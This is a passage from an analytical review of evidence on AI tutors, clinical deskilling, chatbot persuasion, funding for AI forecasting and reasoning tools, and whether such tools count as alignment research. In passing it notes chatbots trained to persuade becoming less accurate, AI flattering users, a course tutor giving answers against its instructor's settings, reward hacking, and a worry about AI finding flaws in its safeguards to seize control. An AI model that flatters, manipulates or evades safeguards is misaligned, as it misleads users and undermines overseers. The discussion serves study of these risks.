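Newer trials followed students for longer and reached conflicting results. The largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers asked instructors to design AI help for their own courses. They assigned some classes to introduce it immediately and others to wait a term, then compared exam results with those from earlier years. Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, and the analysis included only exams that did not allow AI.

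Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, 24 of the 48 mathematics classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class discussed what they had found. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

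*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studied a large US public university where 30 instructors taught courses with or without access to an AI tutor. A smaller experiment, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), gave university students a textbook to study for a test, with or without an AI tutor.

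| Trial | Students | Effect of the AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Bray and colleagues | 7,200 | +0.26 to +0.32 on exams |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 | +0.23 on a test |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 | −0.37 on final grades |

An improvement of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, while a fall of 0.37 would move them to about the 36th.

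Each result has a weakness. Google tested its own product, and its trial compared AI lessons with ordinary ones, so some of the gain may have come from the new lesson structure rather than Gemini. The estimate by Li, Bray and colleagues for whole classes has a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.51. The loss at the US university comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance. Final grades also measure unaided skill less directly than a supervised exam does, because they may include coursework.

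The trials suggest that whether an AI tutor helps depends partly on how it fits into the course. At the US university, students with the tutor participated much less in their course's online learning system, by 0.90 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues think the tutor may have drawn students away from existing learning activities without offering anything as useful. In the trial across 19 universities, AI had no detectable effect on participation. Instructors there had built AI into the course, for example as a simulated client students had to interview, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

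In Sierra Leone, too, students had to work through problems themselves, because Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. But students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. If an epistemic tool followed the same pattern, it would benefit strong reasoners more than the people who most need help.

Holding help back does not always lead to better results. Fischer and colleagues made one group read on their own before using the tutor and let another use it throughout. The group with unrestricted access did significantly better. Perhaps adults preparing for a test with money at stake ask for explanations, while teenagers working through exercises ask for answers, but the experiment was not designed to show this.

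How AI help is structured may matter more than whether it is restricted. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with mathematics practice in which students had to get three answers in a row right. On its own, that requirement did not improve results on a later test. Combining it with an AI tutor produced the most encouraging results, though they were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised.

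In *StudentBench* (2026), a study of 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, a US exam for graduate school admission, one-hour sessions with AI tutors and with human tutors produced equivalent gains. An hour is too short to show whether people come to rely on the tutor.

Tests of knowledge may miss a decline in how hard people think. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which help from a language model reduced students' mental effort and made their scientific inquiry shallower. They also cite a study that found differences in brain activity between people writing essays with and without AI help. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the ChatGPT users in that study showed the least neural engagement. Lower effort is a plausible early sign of lost skill, but it could equally mean that the tool had removed some drudgery. Researchers can tell which only by testing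 people later without the tool.

### Doctors when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Zhou summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some patients but not others. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before to 22.4 percent after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

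This study is the most cited evidence that AI erodes an existing skill, but it has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and the patients seen before and after it arrived differed in sex and sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, though others may remain. They did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they changed their habits instead.

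A Norwegian trial supports that suggestion. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
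|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial could have missed a modest change, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

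Pedersen and colleagues suggest why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, a habit that could carry over to examinations without it.

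This is only partly reassuring for epistemic tools, because their users will seldom give them up for good. An official who lets an AI system read most reports, and reads a few important ones unaided, is like the Polish doctors. If the official has lost the habit of reading carefully, still having the ability may be of little use.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and reasonably classed loss of unaided skill as a "signal", a finding that needs better studies before anyone treats it as established. The evidence that an ordinary chatbot can stop students from learning is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial.

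### Correcting people and misleading them

People can also judge badly while they still have the tool. In one trial that Sánchez describes, doctors made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so having access to a good model did not mean that the doctors used it well. In other studies, people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice from a language model misled even doctors trained in using AI. A short course on the limits of AI is therefore unlikely to be enough protection.

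Marchal and colleagues note that chatbots can also change what people believe about public questions. In the most encouraging trials, people told a chatbot which conspiracy theory they believed and why, the chatbot replied with facts about the evidence they had given, and their belief in the theory fell. But in large experiments on political persuasion in 2025, training chatbots to be more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

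Both results depend on a language model's ability to respond immediately and in detail to the particular reasons a person gives. Someone who thinks a building's collapse was staged because fire cannot melt steel may never have met anyone who could explain that steel loses its strength well below its melting point. A chatbot can explain this and then answer the next objection. It can also be just as specific when the details are false, and a listener who knew no engineering would have trouble telling the true explanation from the false one.

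The outcome therefore depends largely on what the developer rewards. If a model is rewarded for changing someone's mind, it gains as much from a convincing false detail as from a true one. The COVID-19 debate experiment showed the same problem on a small scale when a lone adviser moved many judges towards whichever answer it had been told to defend.

The conspiracy trials also don't show whether participants became better at judging evidence. Researchers could count a drop in belief as a success because they already knew the theories were weak. Participants ended up closer to the truth on one subject, but that may be because they trusted a fluent chatbot. A useful follow-up would have the same people talk to a second chatbot that argued for something false, and compare them with people who had never talked to the first.

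Finnveden has suggested that developers could train an AI system to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false, and to warn users when they meet one. The warnings might teach people which arguments to distrust, or people might accept them without thinking. Researchers could test this by switching the warnings off after a few weeks and checking whether users still spot such arguments.

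### What people ask for in practice

Conversation records show how people use AI when they have a choice. In the Turkish school, students mostly asked for the answer. In Sierra Leone, only 5 percent of conversations focused on getting direct answers, while 91 percent were mainly about building understanding or skill. The two groups used different models and instructions, but they also worked in different settings. The students in Sierra Leone shared a device with a partner in a lesson their teacher had planned, and they knew a class discussion would follow.

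University students used AI less consistently. Several of the 25 instructors whom Li, Bray and colleagues interviewed said that some students used it a great deal while others tried it once, or that use rose as deadlines approached. Instructors could not always make the AI behave as they intended. One changed the instructions several times, but the AI "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Among students who commented on what they disliked or would improve, only 4 percent mentioned relying on AI too much, and nearly 24 percent wanted to use it more regularly.

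Outside the classroom, a 2026 Anthropic study of real conversations with Claude found that users seldom handed over their judgement in the most serious ways. Even a rare pattern can affect many people when a product has millions of users. Conversation records also show only what a person asked and how the AI replied, not whether the person would have noticed a wrong answer. A person may write "just tell me what to do" and then check the advice with a friend, or ask careful questions and still believe every reply.

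### Whether people need to keep the skill

Losing a skill may not matter if a tool can do the work. Most people gave up mental arithmetic when calculators became cheap, and few regret it, because they had better uses for the time. The same argument applies to colonoscopy. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor who uses AI, even one who has become somewhat worse at working without it. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, sums up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but warns that a biased system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised.

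Comparing AI to a calculator makes sense when the AI tool is reliable, nearly always available, and not biased toward a particular answer. Calculator users can also catch the worst errors with a rough estimate, so they need to keep only a little of their arithmetic skill. Aviation is a harder case because pilots must still be able to fly on the occasions when the autopilot cannot. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot after finding that they relied on it too much.

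Judging an AI system's account of its own safety is harder still. The official with 30 days to advise on a release has no rough estimate to compare it with, and the system or its developer may have an interest in the conclusion. Relying on AI to weigh evidence could also weaken the skill the official needs to notice a mistake. People can safely stop doing long division because they can still tell when a bill looks wrong, but if they stop weighing evidence, they are much less able to check the AI's work.

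This suggests people should be selective about which skills they protect. An official loses little by forgetting how to search a database or format a table. It would be worse to lose the habit of asking what a conclusion depends on, what evidence is missing and who benefits if people believe it.

Some people who want epistemic tools built also worry that relying on AI could weaken people's own reasoning. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden points out that people and groups have until now needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If they could leave every decision to capable AI, they could become much worse at reasoning without losing power. He is unsure how much this pressure has mattered in the past, but can't rule out that it has been important. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, alongside technical systems for tracing where information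 came from.

The possible tools that Finnveden lists could easily produce a mix of the two effects. One would write practice questions for habits of thought that a user wants to strengthen, much like the tutors that worked. Another would constantly check facts and supply relevant statistics as the user reads. That would probably make the user's beliefs more accurate at the time, but it would also remove many chances to learn to be suspicious. He recommends testing whether such tools help people answer difficult questions, and it would be worth repeating the test after taking the tools away.

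### Designs to copy and tests to run

The best-supported design has users do some of the reasoning before the AI does it for them. Hints prevented the harm in the Turkish trial, and most instructors in the 19-university trial required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer. The experiments with paid raters also support this design, since quotations helped beginners more than verdicts did. The result from Fischer and colleagues is a reason to treat it as a default that allows exceptions, especially for motivated adults.

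The same principle favours having people make their own forecast, or rate a claim on an argument map, before they see the software's number. Sánchez recommends something similar for doctors, who would form their own diagnosis, treat the AI's as one more piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. The proposal is sensible but, as Sánchez acknowledges, still needs a trial.

The evidence also favours using the tool as part of work that someone has organised. Teachers planned the lessons in Sierra Leone, and instructors adapted the AI to their own courses. A ministry could copy this by having two people examine a case with the AI and then defend their conclusion to colleagues. This would be harder to do in an app for the general public, because users have no teacher and can switch to a rival app that just gives the answer.

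These trials measured skills with clear right answers, mostly in students and over no more than a few terms. None followed experienced analysts using a forecasting tool or an argument map for a year. Such a trial could give one group a tool that states conclusions, a second group a tool that asks for the user's own view first, and a third group no AI. At the end, everyone would judge new cases unaided. The first two groups would also judge some cases with a secretly altered tool, as in the adversarial experiment Finnveden proposed.

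## Two funders that chose differently

A year-long trial of this kind would probably need a donor, because few companies want to pay for evidence that their product weakens its users' judgment. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, both invited proposals for reasoning tools. Coefficient Giving is much the larger funder and has a programme on global catastrophic risks. Both feared that leaders would make disastrous mistakes about AI. By the end of March 2026, Coefficient Giving had closed the fund behind its call for proposals, while FLF was running the evidence competition and considering what to support next.

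### Twelve weeks to build a prototype

FLF's fellowship on AI for human reasoning ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Fellows received between $25,000 and $50,000, a desk in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, and expert advice. They would choose a problem, build a prototype, plan how to take it further, and present the result to possible funders, including FLF. FLF offered to keep supporting some of them or to help them start an organisation.

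In its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) said this work could be "decisive in averting existential risk". FLF reasoned that AI will bring fast changes with very high stakes that may disorient leaders. Leaders may misunderstand what is happening, or understand it but fail to act together, and either could end in catastrophe. AI tools could help people follow events, make decisions they would stand by, and coordinate. FLF hoped this would calm races between rivals, stop small self-interested groups from exploiting less organised ones, and prevent the worst errors of judgment.

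This is close to Forethought's argument but puts more weight on coordination. FLF thought its theory held whether AI advanced suddenly or gradually. That suits a funder who does not know which to expect, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any tool that helps people understand or cooperate would fit it. FLF mostly let the fellows choose their projects.

Nathan Young's AI writer for Community Notes came out of this work. In a post under the username nathanpmyoung, Young reported that people had seen its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. Young doubted that the team would have done the work without money from FLF and Jaan Tallinn. Young also called the note writer "mediocre" and planned to raise money for an organisation that would take the Community Notes algorithm to other social networks.

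FLF's money seems to have made a difference to this project, but probably much less to AI-written notes in general. X had already opened the system to automated writers, and others soon used it. Indicator wrote in May 2026 that power over the notes was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, which suggests that a small grant could buy influence at that stage. But a month later, the program run by X's owner was writing more than half of the displayed notes.

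Fellows also worked on Polis 2.0, a new version of the deliberation tool that Taiwan used in 2015. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, lists Polis 2.0 as a current product on a preview of its 2026 website. Polis had users long before the fellowship, so the new version's survival is weak evidence that twelve weeks of support can establish a new tool.

In a later exchange with readers of Forethought's newsletter, someone apparently replying from FLF's side said that several projects from the 2025 group were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. Continued funding shows that FLF still liked the projects, not that anybody relied on them. Better evidence of reliance would be an agency or company that paid for a tool itself, or kept using it after the grant ran out.

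One reader in that exchange asked whether people would trust the underlying AI models not to be subtly biased. The reader worried that even if a tool were perfectly fair, half the public would think it leaned left and the other half right, and suggested building a separate model with fully public training data. The reply was that developers would partly find out as they went and could correct problems by changing models or instructions, and that tests of a model's "epistemic virtue", such as whether it flatters or manipulates users, might be a foundation for other tools. Coefficient Giving had invited proposals for very similar tests.

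### What Coefficient Giving asked for

Coefficient Giving told subscribers about its call for proposals in its December 2025 newsletter. Its *Request for Proposals* described plans for about $8 million to $10 million in grants, typically $100,000 to $1 million each for projects lasting six months to two years. Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's first long case for this work, contributed substantially to the text.

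The call had two parts. The first was AI for forecasting, where Coefficient Giving was more certain of what it wanted and expected to fund more projects. Besides AI forecasters, it asked for tools that connect a forecast to a decision. A question decomposer, for instance, would break a vague question, such as what overall effect a new law will have, into quantities that people can measure and forecast. Other tools would build explicit models of cause and effect, write scenarios, or explain a forecast to someone who has to act on it.

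Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts to be relevant as well as accurate. Its example of an accurate but unhelpful forecast was one showing a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45 to 60 percent. That change matters a great deal, but it gives most people no reason to act differently. A forecast of how much a particular carbon tax would cut emissions is more useful to the person deciding on the tax. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that people making such decisions wanted the tool.

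The second part, AI for sound reasoning, covered the weaknesses that Coefficient Giving did not expect companies to fix. It thought companies would reduce obvious factual errors, because customers notice them, but would leave subtler biases that do not hurt sales. Flattery may even help sales. The call suggested several ways to look for such problems:

- Ask people questions about a subject after they have talked to an AI, and see whether they are better informed.
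- Ask a model to explain an answer, change the factor it cites, and check whether the answer changes too.
- Put the same question in different political language and compare the replies.
- See whether a model can predict the topics on which it will be biased or inconsistent.

It also asked for fact-checkers, programs that trace a claim to its first source, and a tool that reads a debate and proposes bets the two sides could make. These overlap heavily with what FLF's fellows and competition entrants were building. Coefficient Giving reasoned, much as FLF might have, that decision-makers facing a new technology under time pressure would probably make serious mistakes. It had considered whether the grants might speed up AI and judged that they would more likely do good.

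The two funders differed more in how they awarded money. FLF paid people for three months to find out what was worth building. Coefficient Giving wanted a realistic plan, relevant experience and an explanation of how the project would improve on existing work. The smallest grant in Coefficient Giving's usual range would have covered two to four FLF stipends.

### A fund that closed before it reported

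Coefficient Giving closed applications on 6 February 2026 and announced on 25 February that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

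Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. Its pages for the call and the fund do not list which proposals succeeded or how much of the $8 million to $10 million it spent. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the tools failed. Coefficient Giving might have lost confidence in forecasting, or decided that its AI staff should handle the grants.

The speed of AI progress may have influenced Coefficient Giving, though nobody outside the organisation knows whether it did. According to the call, general models might reach the level of superforecasters before 2030 without any special training. Specialised systems probably reached it by July 2026, and general models were only months behind. A two-year grant for a more accurate forecaster would have run until about 2028, long after the market had supplied one. This would be a good reason to spend less on accuracy, but not on question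 decomposers or tests for flattery.

The change affected small organisations such as the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, and an AI program that writes models in it. The call had named that program as an example of existing work in one of its target areas. QURI explained in the discussion of *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that most funders it might approach now concentrated on fields such as technical AI safety and biological risk. It said that two funders that had been interested in its kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, "both closed fairly quickly". QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. When a field has so few donors, it can lose a working team because one donor reorganises, regardless of the team's results.

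### What $100 million had bought

In spring 2026, after the closure became public, Marcus Abramovitch argued that donors in effective altruism should stop funding forecasting. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time.) Abramovitch was himself a successful forecaster who had been ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

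Abramovitch roughly estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Tens of millions had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, and Metaculus was receiving millions a year. Abramovitch expected that much money to have produced decisions that were demonstrably better because of a forecast, but could find hardly any. Other causes had clear results, such as hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a charity that distributes malaria nets. A donor may reasonably fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, but has to stop funding them when they fail.

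Abramovitch also thought people had started with forecasting and then looked for a use for it, as others had with blockchain. If forecasts were valuable, donors would be paying teams to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and software. Forecasting is also fun, so someone who moves a market's estimate from 57 to 53 percent may feel they have improved the world's knowledge when they have mainly played a game.

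Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied that much of its influence was confidential. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at British and American government agencies. Rosenberg could not give details of most of this, but had shared some with the institute's funders. Its public influence included citations in the International AI Safety Report and other documents for policymakers.

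Only one of the examples lets an outsider trace a forecast to a decision. In a tournament on existential risk, the institute's forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would not settle the main disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its call. According to Rosenberg, Coefficient Giving told the institute that the tournament had influenced the decision.

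This is real evidence of influence, but the decision was a donor's choice to fund more research, and a sceptic would want to know whether the new benchmarks helped anyone. Unlike the reluctant officials whom epistemic tools are supposed to reach, Coefficient Giving needed little persuading that forecasts were useful, because its grantmakers make forecasts about their grants.

Another participant raised the harder problem that influence can do harm. By this critic's account, superforecasters in the tournament had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at only about 1 percent. If they were badly wrong, advising AI companies based on such forecasts could have made the companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber attacks, on which superforecasters and specialists tended to agree. That agreement is somewhat reassuring,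 but it would be more so if the two groups had reached their views independently. Rosenberg also admitted to being "underwhelmed" by how well both groups had predicted AI progress.

Abramovitch is right that there is little public evidence of results for the money spent. But malaria nets are too demanding a comparison, because a charity can count nets and estimate deaths, while a think tank that talks a minister out of a bad law has nothing similar to count. Rosenberg proposed comparing the institute with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, but conceded that evaluations of such groups are usually disappointing. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show that forecasting does well.

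A third participant, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science research, suggested that people pool the cases they know about, including private ones, and estimate how much money the forecasts affected and how much they improved its use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency spends $500 million a year and consults forecasts for a tenth of it. The forecasts are worth $1 million a year if they make that $50 million do 2 percent more good, and $5 million a year if they make it do 10 percent more. To match its cost, a research group that spends $10 million a year would need ten such agencies in the first case and two in the second.

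The calculation depends almost entirely on the improvement, which nobody has measured. An independent reviewer could at least read the confidential cases and ask the officials involved what they would have done otherwise. The reviewer's independence would also address Abramovitch's doubt that people employed in forecasting could judge its value impartially.

Most of the $100 million went to work with human forecasters, so the results are weak evidence about how well AI tools perform. They are more relevant to whether decision-makers act on the forecasts they receive, which is a weak point in the case for epistemic tools generally. Until recently, supporters could blame cost when officials ignored forecasts, since a good team took weeks to answer a question. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, and to let officials ask their exact questions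 and use confidential documents. If officials still ignore forecasts that cost a few dollars, Abramovitch's explanation will seem much more plausible.

### Competing with AI safety for the same money

One reader of the exchange noticed that removing the AI examples from Rosenberg's reply left almost nothing. The reader concluded that this kind of forecasting should count as a branch of AI safety, and that it would then have to meet a higher standard because it would compete with everything else an AI safety budget could fund.

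For example, suppose a donor can afford four grants of equal size and scores the possible projects by how much good each would do. Three forecasting projects score 6, 5 and 3, and four AI safety projects score 9, 8, 7 and 4. If the donor reserves two grants for each field, the winners score 6, 5, 9 and 8, a total of 28. If all seven projects compete for the four grants, the winners score 9, 8, 7 and 6, a total of 30. The forecasting project that scored 5 loses its grant, even though it is as good as before.

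Moving forecasting grants into a programme on AI would have roughly this effect, assuming the programme holds them to its usual standard. It would also change which projects are funded. Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of the projects from its call to deal directly with catastrophic risks, because it thought good reasoning tools carry over from one subject to another. A fund for AI safety has more reason to prefer a forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks to a general tool for checking arguments, even if the general tool would eventually help more people.

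The bar for funding also depends on how much money there is. If the donor in the example could afford five grants, the second forecasting project would win one in open competition. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, expects donations to rise sharply soon and thinks there are too few organisations to use them. The new fund will mainly support technical safety and governance, but forecasting is one of its named supporting fields. Even Abramovitch, who welcomed the closure of Coefficient Giving's fund, expected Coefficient Giving to still give at least $5 million to forecasting in 2026 or 2027.

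Rosenberg accepted that donors should compare the institute's work with other AI grants, since most of its funding had gone to projects about AI or to automating forecasting, but wanted donors to treat "AI measurement" as a separate category alongside governance and technical safety. This category would cover evidence on how fast AI is advancing, how dangerous it is in particular fields and which policies work.

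A reasonable argument for a separate category is that a donor who scores projects one at a time will probably underrate a forecast that slightly improves twenty other grants. But a separate category also protects weak projects from competition, which is much of what Abramovitch objected to. A donor could reduce this problem by making forecasting projects compete with projects that measure AI in other ways, such as Epoch's tests of models on real work, and by asking the people who run the other grants which results they used.

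Developers of tools with a wider public purpose can seek funding elsewhere. The Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* funds AI projects for democratic life without claiming that they will prevent a catastrophe. It drew 1,073 applications from 114 countries, and 29 percent of the applications focused on defending the integrity of information. A new version of Polis would fit well there. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes a programme that avoids choosing a label. The institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression supported both a news monitor that sets opposing views side by side and a training method that exposes signs of reward hacking. The training method is much closer to alignment research.

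Tests of whether AI models flatter users, mislead them or misstate their own confidence are in a more awkward position. They are less visible to the public than a deliberation website, and Coefficient Giving doubted that companies would fix the subtler faults unprompted. It had planned to fund such tests from the half of its call that it was less certain about, but in its notice about the future it mentions only forecasting grants.

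## Is this alignment research? The objection and the replies

Whether an alignment budget should pay for tests of flattery and bias, or for epistemic tools in general, depends on an objection that critics have seldom set out in full. Most of it appears in comment threads under posts by people who favour the tools. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum post, states part of it at greater length, arguing against speeding up AI abilities for the sake of safety research. Its author had not seen anyone else write up the arguments clearly. The post is mainly about making AI better at philosophy and other conceptual work, but much of it applies to epistemic tools.

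Critics tend to combine four objections: the work speeds up dangerous AI, companies will do it anyway, it doesn't change AI systems' goals, and a tool is no more trustworthy than the model it runs on. These need separate answers, partly because they are in tension with one another. For example, if a company was about to build a tool anyway, a donor who pays for it a little earlier can hardly have sped up AI much.

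### Speeding up dangerous AI

If a team publishes a hundred thousand forecasting questions with their answers, AI companies could train their next models on them or compete for the best score, and good results might attract investors. A model that has learned to predict the consequences of events may also get better at predicting the consequences of its own actions, which would help it carry out a plan its developer did not want.

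Coefficient Giving considered the risks from training data and benchmarks before it invited proposals. It judged that the grants would probably do more good than harm because the budget was modest and most of the work would apply models to particular tasks rather than improve the models. It also expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and it tried to word the call for proposals to avoid rewarding work on agentic or deceptive abilities. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about investment, comparing the hype from a few projects with the billions companies already spend. It advises people to choose safer projects, such as fact-checkers, over tools for strategic planning or persuasion. It adds that some speed-up could be worth accepting if the tools greatly improved important decisions.

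The point about scale is convincing if progress depends on spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry spends $200 billion a year and that progress is proportional to spending. An extra $10 million would make a year's progress arrive about 26 minutes sooner. But a cheap idea can spread widely. The post on differential acceleration gives the example of the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers and helped lead to reasoning models. A technique that brought dangerous AI forward by a week would have nearly 400 times the effect of the extra $10 million, however little it cost to find.

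Coefficient Giving's point about applying models to particular tasks covers HowTruthful, the Habermas Machine and most of the bots that write Community Notes. It does not cover systems that generate forecasting questions for training AI forecasters, which Coefficient Giving's own call also invited. Finnveden favours building those systems too, but he does not recommend research on how to train models mainly on AI-written data, because it would be very useful for capabilities and companies will probably explore it themselves.

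A deeper disagreement is whether anyone can improve an AI system's reasoning without making it more capable in general. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski worries that a company will ask an early powerful AI to solve alignment and receive "slop", meaning research that looks fine but is wrong. An AI with better judgment would be safer in that situation. Steve Byrnes objected in the comments that an AI that produces slop is almost the same as an AI that doesn't work very well, so fixing the slop would make it more powerful. A commenter on Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* agreed that much of research consists of judging what is known and what follows from it, but doubted that capabilities had to rise as fast as good judgment.

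The post on differential acceleration agrees with Byrnes. Poor judgment and unreliability on questions without clear answers hold back research that makes AI more capable, as well as safety research. If AI advances faster, everyone else has less time. The author doubts that AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for safety advocates to get bills through the US Congress, but thinks AI companies would find it very helpful.

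A commenter who builds training data to improve AI's philosophical reasoning replied that training a model on a narrow skill usually improves only that skill. For example, one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it better at doing so in English. The commenter also thought outsiders could add little to abilities that companies were already working hard on. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects that kind of excuse, arguing that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up AI, even if others would soon do similar work.

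The commenter worried more about abilities that would help an AI seize control but that companies are not trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it. An outside project could make this risk meaningfully worse.

This complaint is weak against tools that use an existing model for a specific job, as most of the tools built so far do. It is a good reason for caution about training models to forecast or to reason better in general, but it applies to alignment research too. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with a critic slightly raised a model's best accuracy in mathematics. The post on differential acceleration itself describes training on human ratings as an attempt at alignment that accidentally improved capabilities.

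### Companies that would build the tools anyway

80,000 Hours accepts that people usually make less difference when they build something companies already want to sell, but replies that a project could still bring a tool into use sooner. Even a project that loses to a rival might produce knowledge or attract investors who speed up the next one. The point about investors sits awkwardly with the argument that the field will attract too little investment to matter, although investment in fact-checkers need not fund more powerful models.

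80,000 Hours also warns that if we wait for the market, good tools may arrive only after AI has matched human abilities, when it may be too late to avoid a catastrophe. Its example of a slow market is the mRNA vaccine. Scientists had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example shows that a technology can exist for years before people get a product they badly need, though nobody could have made a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus appeared.

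Coefficient Giving replies more specifically that the market will leave subtle errors and flattery uncorrected. The commenter on Forethought's article was more hopeful, expecting businesses to pay for correct AI over pleasant AI. That should work where a business finds out that the AI was wrong. For example, an accounting firm will notice a false total, but a minister may never learn that a plan praised by an AI adviser was bad.

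The complaint is largely right about AI forecasters, which donors could have sped up by at most six to nine months, and about writing Community Notes, where the company behind X was soon producing more than half of the displayed notes. It is less true of public measurement, such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, but companies do run some useful tests. Google DeepMind worked on the experiment in which its own fact-checker's verdicts misled raters. It had a practical reason to, because developers need reliable ratings to train their models. They have less reason to find out whether using an AI adviser for a year makes an official worse at weighing evidence.

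### Tools that leave a model's goals untouched

If an AI system has dangerous goals, it will still have them after every voter has read an accurate Community Note. This is the main reason for calling the tools civic technology, and surveys of the field mostly draw the boundary in a similar place:

- *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, from 2023, left out forecasting along with other work it called "technical policy".
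- *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* listed Elicit under "Miscellaneous", and had a heading for "pluralistic alignment / collective intelligence".
- *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* set aside policy, work on society's resilience, and much that was closer to products. It included debate, and a category for research that treats AI-assisted institutions as things to align.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew a wider boundary, including forecasts of AI's effects in risk assessment. That covers forecasts about AI, but not necessarily a general forecasting tool for officials.

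The surveys' omissions are decisions about scope, not a rejection of the work. The 2023 survey even called the technical policy work "cool". A commenter on the 2024 survey who works on collective intelligence accepted that this was "not really 'technical AI safety'", but said it addressed two of the field's standard problems: that somebody else may release an unsafe superintelligence first, and how to make sure any decisive action to prevent this is fair and sane. The commenter thought coordination would matter more if alignment turned out to be very hard, since people would then have to hold back from building systems they could not control.

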